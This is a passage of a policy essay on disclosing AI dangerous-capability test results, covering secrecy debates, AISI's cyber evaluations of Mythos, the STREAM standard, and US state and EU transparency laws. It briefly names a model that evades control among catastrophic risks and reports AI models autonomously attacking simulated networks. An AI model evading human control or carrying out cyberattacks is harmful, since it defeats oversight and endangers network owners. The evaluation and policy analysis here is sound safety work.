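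The MKULTRA case also shows that an agency can overestimate how much its sources want secrecy. The trial judge found that "the chief desire for confidentiality was on the part of the CIA". Of the 80 institutions the CIA asked for permission to name, 59 agreed. An AI tester could seek permission before the test, by agreeing with the developer in writing to publish the verdict and keep the rest confidential.

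Too much secrecy may also discourage developers from sharing test results, because a company that doesn't know how officials will use a result has a reason to show them less. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to Semafor about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

### A head start for defenders and for the state's own hackers

When only the government knows what a new model can do, it can prepare before anyone else. A Semafor commentary argued that the real use of the White House framework was to give the government "a head start on what’s coming". The writer thought this could be valuable for both cyber defence and cyberattack, and was something "you’d want to keep private anyway".

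Keeping test results secret can help defenders. When Mythos found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours, the people running those systems could start repairs before publishing anything that might help an intruder. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* quotes Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, as saying his agency wants "access to all the models" on the market, and lists testing the security of classified networks among the possible uses.

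This is a very good reason to withhold unpatched vulnerabilities and the transcripts that reveal them, but only until the owner has fixed the flaws. A lead over other countries may not last long either. Bostrom, discussing military technology, suggests that it may be impossible to keep secret a lead of more than about one generation over the enemy. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were asking officials to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, attackers could already get similar help elsewhere.

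A secret verdict gives a head start only to the defenders who are told about it, which might include government networks and trusted partners. For a hospital that isn't told, a public warning that a model can now break into ordinary company networks might be the only notice it ever gets. Withholding the verdict therefore makes sense for defence only if a public warning would help attackers more than it would help all the defenders who weren't told.

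If the NSA planned to use a model to attack a foreign government's computers, publishing even a bare verdict on the model could prompt that government to strengthen them. This is probably the best argument for keeping the verdict secret. But the NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both attacks and defends networks. The same software may run in a foreign ministry and in American hospitals, and the NSA's hackers benefit for as long as nobody fixes it. The agency therefore has a reason to value secrecy more highly than the hospitals would.

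The Semafor commentary conceded that hiding the whole process "does not inspire confidence", but said the government wasn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If so, publishing the process would give attackers very little.

### Who notices when the agency is wrong

An agency can correct a mistaken decision to keep results secret only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the NSA clears a dangerous model because the agency's hacking tasks are badly designed and even a very capable model fails them. If the agency published the scores and a description of the tasks, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests and ask why the results differed. If it published nothing, the people best placed to spot the error would be its own staff and the developer, who would have little reason to complain because its model was cleared.

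Developers do complain that the government is too restrictive, but a company's complaint is weak evidence by itself, because the company would have a reason to object even if the government were right. Anthropic, for example, said in June that the security concern the government had raised did not justify the directive against its models.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities, "we [the public] wouldn’t know". The Semafor commentary compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe. The comparison also supports the critics, because aviation became safer partly through accident reports that everyone in the industry could read.

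MKULTRA is an extreme example of what can go wrong. Researchers secretly gave people LSD and other dangerous drugs, and at least two people died. The CIA's own inspector general documented the controversial parts of the programme in 1963, but the agency kept funding the programme until 1966, and the public learned of those parts only in the 1970s. By then the CIA had destroyed most of the files. The roughly 8,000 pages it found in 1977 were mostly financial records that had survived by accident.

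The CIA's inspector general noticed the problem with MKULTRA and reported it inside the agency, where nobody had to tell the public. A flawed AI test is a much more ordinary failure, but it could stay hidden for the same reason. People who want security agencies to decide alone still need to say who else would see the withheld results, and what that person could do if the agency ignored a warning.

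## The case for publishing results by default

Supporters of publication by default generally accept that some details have to stay secret. They disagree with supporters of agency control about whether officials should have to justify withholding a result or outsiders should have to justify seeing it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology took this view of the government's review framework in a September 2026 letter to President Trump. They conceded that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but said the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity.

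The letter is a request for the rules of the review, not for test results, so someone could sign it and still want every score kept secret. But its main reason, that the public must be able to oversee a government that can restrict access to AI, is also a reason to publish results. Nobody can tell whether officials applied the rules sensibly without knowing what the tests found.

### Who uses a published result

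Other scientists can find mistakes in a test only if they know how the testers ran it. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. This suggested o3 was no better at virology than o1. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, which doesn't help anyone make a virus but let outsiders know what to check.

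Customers use test results to choose between models. Senator Budd's office pointed out that CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) criticised CAISI's "refusal to publish findings" on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Such findings seem unlikely to help a hacker.

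Several people described other uses for the results in declarations supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The investor Tom Chavez (2026) said in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* that his firm had launched software that sends each task to the most suitable model, which requires knowing how the models perform. He said the secrecy since June had severely impeded this work. Chavez has money at stake, and his firm can run its own tests on any model it can buy. Justin Hendrix (2026), the editor of Tech Policy Press, said in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* that reporters had to rely on officials' descriptions of documents that no journalist had seen. He also cited a warning that many cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not learn how the models had scored.

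State legislators have a similar problem. California's legislature was considering a bill under which private bodies would check AI models against safety standards, including for cybersecurity. State senator Josh Becker said in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) that legislators could not decide whether to copy the federal framework, add to it or depart from it, because none of them was allowed to read it. He also said openness had improved the California bill, because consumer advocates read an early draft and objected to a clause on liability, which the legislature then removed.

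All these people need the information before they act. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that a later court victory could not restore the chance to influence a vote or investment that had already happened. This is a good reply to the claim that officials can always correct excessive secrecy by releasing a result later. For example, a hospital that would have strengthened its network in May gets little from a warning in November.

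### Pressure on developers, and consent

A developer that expects a bad result to become public has a reason to fix the fault first. This incentive works best for faults in safeguards. If testers report that a model explains how to culture a pathogen to anyone who claims to be a teacher, the developer will look careless until it stops the model from doing that.

Publication puts less pressure on a developer to reduce its model's capabilities. A company that sells to security teams may be happy for the public to know that its model is excellent at hacking, and Anthropic itself publicised Mythos's abilities. Publishing capability results is more useful as a warning to everyone else.

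The argument from consent is that people should not have to bear a serious risk that somebody else has chosen for them and hidden from them. Someone who never uses AI can still have an operation cancelled because a model helped a criminal break into the hospital's computers. She can't avoid the risk by choosing a different product. She can only vote or press for better rules, and to do that she needs to know that the risk exists.

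Voters can support a country's defence policy without reading its war plans, but they still know roughly what the armed forces are for and whether the country is at war. Voters who never hear any verdicts on AI models can't judge whether the government is being too strict or too lax. The consent argument is therefore strong for publishing verdicts and the rules of testing, but it doesn't entitle voters to a transcript of a successful attack.

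### Crash tests and drug approval

Governments already publish safety results for other products. The US government crashes new cars into barriers and publishes star ratings that buyers can compare. A drug company must show the regulator its trial results before selling a new medicine, and the regulator publishes much of its assessment.

Some of this also applies well to AI. An outside tester has less reason than the seller to flatter the product, and a common test lets people compare products. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a model for AI testing. They also note that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks.

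The comparison with crash tests fails because a transcript of a dangerous-capability test, or sometimes even a score, can help an attacker, whereas a crash-test result does not help anyone cause a crash.

Publishing dangerous-capability scores can't be expected to make the market safer the way crash ratings do. People avoid cars with bad crash ratings because they and their families will ride in them. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are usually not the people who bought the model, and a buyer who wants to attack someone will prefer the model rated most dangerous.

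Testers also need AI developers' cooperation to test an unreleased model, whereas an agency testing cars can buy them from a dealer. Drug regulators can count on cooperation because a company can't sell a medicine without submitting its data.

Drug approval is also the better comparison because the regulator can see confidential material, such as manufacturing details, that it does not publish. Most supporters of default publication want something similar for AI, with the finding made public and a specialist reading the parts that are left out. The comparison is limited, though, because a drug trial measures whether a medicine harms the people who take it, and publishing its side effects rarely helps anyone harm others.

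### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) shows that a government can publish useful findings about a dangerous model without releasing everything. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations", while noting that tests touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge. According to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

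This is weaker than publication by default, because the institute chooses the portion and does not promise to explain each omission. It has still published a good deal. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported how Anthropic's model did on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

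The report cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

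In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Because the institute published the number of attempts, readers can check how much the rise from three successes to six means. They could not do this if they knew only that the success rate "doubled". If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would still get at least six of those nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The result on The Last Ones is therefore only weak evidence that the newer version was better. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is stronger evidence.

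The two reports disclosed some layers of the results and held back others:

| Layer | What the April and May reports disclosed |
|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place | Yes, with the models named |
| Verdict | Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them |
| Score | Success rates, average steps completed and comparisons with other models |
| Task design | The number of steps, the estimated human time and the missing defences, with more detail on the simulations in a separate paper |
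| Prompts and tools | The number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could process, but not the prompts |
| Transcripts | No |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | No |

An attacker could learn a little from the April report, which said Mythos kept improving as the institute let it process more text, up to the limit of the test. This suggests that a patient attacker with a large budget would do better. But few outsiders could use Mythos at the time, and those with access would probably have discovered the pattern quickly.

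As well as warning defenders, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. Published evidence also helps people judge a developer's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview because sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Sceptics could point to GPT-5.5, which was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

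In June, AISI said it was making parts of its evaluation software freely available, which lets other testers build on its work without seeing the confidential tasks.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The British reports show what one tester chose to publish. STREAM, by contrast, is a checklist of what any developer should publish when it tests a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

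| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, whether safeguards were on, and how they got the best out of it |
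| Model performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and any notable disagreement |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only how well the developer has described its tests. A report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test could still get full marks, as long as it gave readers enough information to see the problem. The first version covers only sets of test questions or tasks, not studies of how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

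Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or specific conditions under which the developer would have abandoned its conclusions.

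Some of the gaps had no obvious security reason. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, although expert scores were available elsewhere. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of one test. Even so, the original chart showed that the model had improved but not that it might now rival experts.

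### Details that are too dangerous to print

Publishing by default is hardest to defend when a test finds an unpatched flaw in the software that controls a power grid, or a working protocol for making a pathogen more infectious.

Few supporters of publishing by default want to release the details of an unfixed software flaw or a dangerous biological protocol. The details of a software flaw can be withheld until the owner has fixed it. A biological protocol is a harder case because nobody can issue an update that makes people immune, and it may stay dangerous for decades.

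STREAM lets a developer cut the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that asks for a detailed protocol for modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen's name, the trait to enhance and about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still tell that the question demands step-by-step instructions and is about as difficult as the average question in the test.

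A developer that has to leave out more loses no points if it gives the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. A group of senators suggested a similar split in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), asking the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary.

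This answers the objection well if the developer is honest about which details are dangerous. But the developer makes the first decision about what to leave out and can also choose who sees it. A company could call an embarrassing result hazardous and show it to a friendly evaluator. STREAM is voluntary, and it gives the independent body no power to make the company publish material it omitted without good reason.

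## The case for withholding details under an outside check, and the laws that try it

Publishing by default still lets the holder of a result decide which details are too dangerous to print. Supporters of the third position don't want the holder to make the final decision. Under their rule, a developer or agency publishes the finding and withholds parts of the method only where it can show that releasing them would cause harm. It must tell readers that something is missing and why. The secrecy must have an end date, and someone other than the holder must be able to review the decision.

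In the hypothetical cyber test, a model succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts on hard tasks. The developer would publish the 14% success rate, the verdict and the test conditions, but withhold the transcripts of the 14 successes. A note in their place would explain that the transcripts contain working attacks, give the date when the developer will reconsider withholding them, and name the outsider who has read them.

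This arrangement is attractive mainly because an outside reviewer can settle arguments that the public can't. The reviewer can read a transcript and judge whether it would really help an attacker, without showing it to anyone else. Having to give a reason should also prevent some bad redactions before they reach the reviewer. A company lawyer may be willing to black out an embarrassing number but less willing to sign a note claiming that it would help terrorists.

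Most proponents, including McCaslin and colleagues in the STREAM standard and the senators who suggested a classified annex, have argued for only parts of this position. American classification rules already call, on paper, for a reason and an end date. State legislators have tried to write the balance between disclosure and secrecy into law. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that public trust "would significantly benefit" from access to information about what advanced models can do, but that releasing some of the reports companies must file could threaten public safety.

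### Objections from both sides

One security objection is that every reviewer is another person who could leak the material. If each person who reads a transcript has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 1.0% with ten readers, and adding three reviewers raises it to about 1.3%. That increase is small enough to accept for a check on most transcripts, but perhaps not on a working recipe for a pathogen that could kill millions.

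This arithmetic leaves out the risk of theft, since a government office that stored the dangerous details from every developer would be a better target for spies than any single company. Reviewers can reduce that risk by reading the material on the developer's premises and taking no copies, but they then depend on the developer to show them everything.

A note explaining a redaction can also reveal sensitive information. If a developer writes that it removed a pathogen's name because the model gave working instructions, an attacker learns that the model can produce such instructions. A vaguer note is safer but of little use to readers.

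Critics of secrecy worry that a weak check will make people feel safer than they are. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* warns that transparency rules should support real trust in AI "rather than provide a false sense of security". Legislators who see "independently reviewed" on a system card might stop asking questions, even if the reviewer saw only a selection of the results or hoped the developer would hire him again. The public could then be worse off than with no check at all, because people at least know to be wary when nobody has reviewed what was withheld.

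The seriousness of this objection depends on whether the reviewer sees the full text and what they can do if they disagree with a redaction. Three American states and the European Union have adopted rules that partly meet the third position's requirements, but the rules differ on both points.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor approved on 29 September 2025, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

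A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside evaluators. Each time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

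Under the California law, the developer can publish "summaries" without giving a score, the number of attempts or a description of the tasks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a model that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". A test of how much a model helps a human hacker who stays in charge may therefore fall outside the definition.

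The developer may redact its published documents where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the full text for five years. In practice the company's own lawyers decide what to redact. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns companies not to redact so much that they undercut their disclosures.

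A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public-records law. If a company never releases a model externally, the summaries may be the only information about the model's dangers that anyone outside the company receives.

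Only California's attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties apply to.

The Act also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This protection could matter a great deal for redactions, because these employees may be the only people who know both what the company removed and whether its reason is true.

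### A redacted biological-uplift score

Suppose a large developer asks 100 volunteers with no laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Twenty of the 50 who can use the new model produce a workable plan, compared with five of the 50 who can't. The model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. Under the company's framework, a model counts as dangerous if it at least triples the rate, so this one has crossed the threshold.

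The company adds safeguards and releases the model. In its transparency report, the company discloses that the model crossed the threshold for biological risk but blacks out the two percentages. It explains in a note that it removed "numerical results" to protect public safety.

A member of the public would see the verdict, the note and the company's description of its threshold. She could work out that the model had at least tripled the success rate, but not whether the rate had gone from 10% to 40% or from 1% to 40%. The report must give the public a way to contact the company, so she could ask for the figures, but the company would not have to supply them.

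The Office of Emergency Services would see the same blacked-out page as the public. SB 53 does not require the company to send the office the full text, and the confidential summaries cover risks from internal use, so they might not include the figures either. The attorney general would also start from the public version. He might learn more from an employee, but he would need investigative powers from outside the Act to demand the full text.

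A court would see nothing unless the attorney general sued. If he did, the judge could ask to read the figures and would have to decide whether removing them was necessary. The company could argue that the percentages would help a malicious group choose between models. That argument is weak here because the company has already disclosed the verdict and put the model on sale. But even if the company lost, the remedy under the Act would be a fine. The Act contains no procedure for ordering a company to publish what it wrongly removed, and after five years the company could delete the figures.

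The company could also have kept the percentages secret more easily, by writing in its summary that "volunteers with the model did better than those without it" and leaving out the numbers. Since this would not have been a redaction, the company would not have had to note the omission or give a reason for it. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that described a fourfold increase as "slight" could be breaking the law. But the Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a vague summary need not be misleading.

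### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have dealt with some of these problems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a redacted summary of the audit.

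The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and omits both the state's access to unredacted protocols and the audit.

The amended RAISE Act is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York wants the framework described "in detail", but the grounds for redaction, the duty to justify it and the five-year retention period are the same. In New York, developers send their confidential summaries on internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Each violation after the first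 can cost a developer up to $3 million.

New York could strengthen its law without passing a new statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might, for example, require developers to publish scores or to send it any text they redact. A developer would probably challenge the redaction rule in court, because legislators had just removed a similar duty from the Act.

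### Illinois's SB 315

Some developers already invite outsiders to review their safety reports. Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025), but the final law does not include them.

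Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Its rules on transparency reports and redaction closely follow California's. It also gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

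To guard against leaks, the legislators let a developer make auditors read the material on its premises, limit their note-taking and forbid them to take anything away. These precautions answer much of the security objection, but they could make a careful audit harder. An auditor who can't copy a table of results, for example, will struggle to check the calculations later with a colleague.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who read the hypothetical uplift study could conclude that hiding the percentages was not necessary to protect public safety, and record this as a material deviation from the law. The auditor could not publish the percentages, and the Act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendation.

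The developer then receives the audit report and redacts it. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and the redacted report, and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. It should not be able to remove the auditor's criticism, since embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction. But it could try to black out the auditor's reasons for thinking a redaction was wrong, arguing that they reveal what it had removed.

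In Illinois, then, the auditor sees the full text but can't release it, and the attorney general, who can sue, doesn't automatically see it. The auditor's public criticism of a redaction may be enough to alert the attorney general, who has much better reason to investigate after reading that an auditor found a redaction unjustified than after seeing only the redaction.

### The EU's Code of Practice

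In the European Union, a public body receives the full report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons or cyberattacks. The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to comply.

The Code is voluntary. Developers can show they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

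A developer that follows the Code's safety chapter sends a full report on the model's risks and tests to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It publishes a summary only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove material from the summary to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the Code does not require the developer to describe and justify each redaction to readers.

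The condition on publishing could be used to justify withholding a lot. A developer might argue that the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. But publishing can warn defenders, which is one way to reduce the risk.

The AI Office would see both percentages from the invented uplift study. If it thought the company had played down the danger, it could use the Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026 and include demanding information, gaining access to a model and ordering a recall. This is a much stronger check on the model than any American state has.

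Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* cites Article 53(7) as a legal basis, and that article extends this protection to developers' technical documentation. Article 78 still lets authorities issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably warn people that a model gives dangerous help with biology, but it would have difficulty publishing the company's test percentages against the company's wishes.

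### What the four sets of rules have in common

| Rules | What the developer publishes | Who sees the full text | Who can challenge a redaction | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results for each released model | The developer | The attorney general, by suing | No end date; the developer keeps the full text for five years |
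| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as in California | The developer | The attorney general, by suing | No end date; the developer keeps the full text for five years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report each year from 2028 | The developer and its auditor | The auditor can criticise it; the attorney general can sue | No end date; the developer keeps the full text for five years, and the audit report for five years after the model is withdrawn |
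| EU, Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The developer and the AI Office | The Commission, through its supervision of the developer | No end date |

None of these rules lets a reader contest a redaction herself. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private people can't sue over violations. A reader can complain to the attorney general, who may have more urgent cases. In the EU, a separate law lets people request documents that the Commission holds and go to court if it refuses. A request for a developer's safety report would face that law's exception for commercial interests and the AI Act's confidentiality rule.

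A company's redactions are harder to contest than the White House's. Protect Democracy could use FOIA to make officials name an exemption for each record they withheld, but nobody outside government can force a developer to give a legal basis for leaving out a test score.

Companies may not want outside reviewers for reasons unrelated to hiding bad results. An auditor costs money, takes up the time of the staff who run the tests, and could carry ideas between developers if hired by several. Letting any reader appeal a redaction would take more money and staff time, and competitors could abuse appeals to seek trade secrets. A state could limit the abuse by sending appeals to a single expert who reads the full text in private and reports only whether the redaction was justified.

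A larger gap is that none of these rules requires government testers to publish anything. The American laws apply to those who train advanced models, and New York and Illinois define a "person" as nongovernmental. The EU's rules apply to the companies that supply the models. CAISI and the National Security Agency could therefore test a model, find it dangerous and keep that secret without breaking any of these rules.

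California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a testing agreement forbade a developer to reveal what the government had found, the law could not require disclosure. The developer would normally still have to summarise its own assessments, but a federal contract that also covered those could release it from that duty.

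## Whether findings can be published without giving away methods

All four sets of rules are based on the assumption that a developer can tell the public what a test found and still keep back the dangerous details. If so, the fear of helping attackers is mostly a reason to hide the method, not the finding. An agency that wants to hide a finding then needs another reason, such as a plan to use the model against a foreign government. But if readers can work out the method from a finding, security agencies have a good case for controlling both.

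Governments faced this problem long before anyone tested AI models. American officials tried to tell the public the general results of work on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a modified flu virus while keeping the details secret, with mixed success.

### The Smyth Report

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write the project's administrative and scientific history. The War Department released the Smyth Report in August 1945, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office.

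Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up a rule for what the report could include. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces it. An item had to be important for understanding the project, or truly useful to American scientists. It also had to be fairly harmless, which the rule defined with two pairs of conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
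- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

According to the FAS account, an item had to meet one condition from each pair. But the rule joins the pairs with "or", so meeting any one of the four conditions would be enough. On either reading, the report left out how to construct a bomb.

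This rule measures danger by how much work a publication would save a competitor, which is more precise than asking whether the information is "sensitive". It also accounts for what people can deduce from a finding, as they could deduce other facts once they knew the bomb worked.

*Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) gives two examples of what Smyth left out of the report. One was the nature of the barriers used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge. The other was that xenon gas unexpectedly absorbed neutrons and nearly stopped the Hanford plutonium plant from working. Smyth wrote that both details would have been enormously valuable to bomb-makers but mattered little to anyone who wanted to understand the project as a whole.

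Even the people responsible for secrecy supported publication. They thought too many people knew about such a spectacular project to keep it completely secret, and that an official account would set the limit on what staff could discuss. Groves's foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

The finding itself may have helped other countries more than the missing details would have. Before 1940, Smyth wrote, physicists around the world knew the basic principles but not whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon. The attack on Hiroshima showed that it could be done. He thought the basic principles and the certainty of success had helped other countries more than American publications or spying had. Smyth had an interest in defending his own report, and he admitted that nobody could really estimate these effects.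 But he could also point out that the United States never officially released information on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union soon built one anyway.

This is good evidence for what Bostrom called an idea hazard, but weaker evidence for keeping such findings secret, because no government could have dropped the bomb without revealing that it worked. The report also had benefits. Smyth found it hard to see how the public could have debated civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946, with less information.

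### Sorting the wartime papers

The Smyth Report covered only a small part of what the project had learned, and its scientists wanted to publish more. In November 1945, Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, sorted the project's subjects into three classes, which the Federation of American Scientists describes:

| Class | What it contained | When to release it |
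|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct use in production or weapons | Immediately |
| II | Science and technology valuable in peacetime but also useful for production or weapons | Depending on how likely and how close war seemed |
| III | Information with immediate military use, including production capacity and the number of bombs | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

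The last class shows that publishing a finding can be dangerous even if the method stays secret. Nobody can build a bomb from knowing how many bombs the United States has, but an enemy could use the number to decide whether to risk a war. Some AI scores could be dangerous in the same way. If an agency tested a model against copies of real American power networks and published the share it broke into, a foreign government could learn how weak those networks were, even if the agency didn't say how the model got in.

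Sorting also took a lot of skilled work. A laboratory director and an expert reviewer examined each document, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreement. At first the Army refused to allow publication of anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guide was supposed to leave details to the reviewers, and they won. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought was very few.

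In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. The laboratories may have put forward their safest papers first, so the same proportion may not apply to all wartime secrets. But the review does show that enough experts, working from a written guide, could separate the safe documents from the dangerous ones.

### The hydrogen bomb article

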